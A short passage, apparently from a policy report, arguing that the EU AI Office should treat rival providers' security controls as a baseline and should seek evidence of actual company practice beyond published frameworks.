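Company practice should therefore count more against a provider than in its favour. If several rivals use a control, a provider without that control should explain its alternative. If no rival uses it, the AI Office should ask whether the control is available and whether the expected attackers could succeed without it. The AI Office also needs evidence of what companies actually do, since the published frameworks contain only promises.
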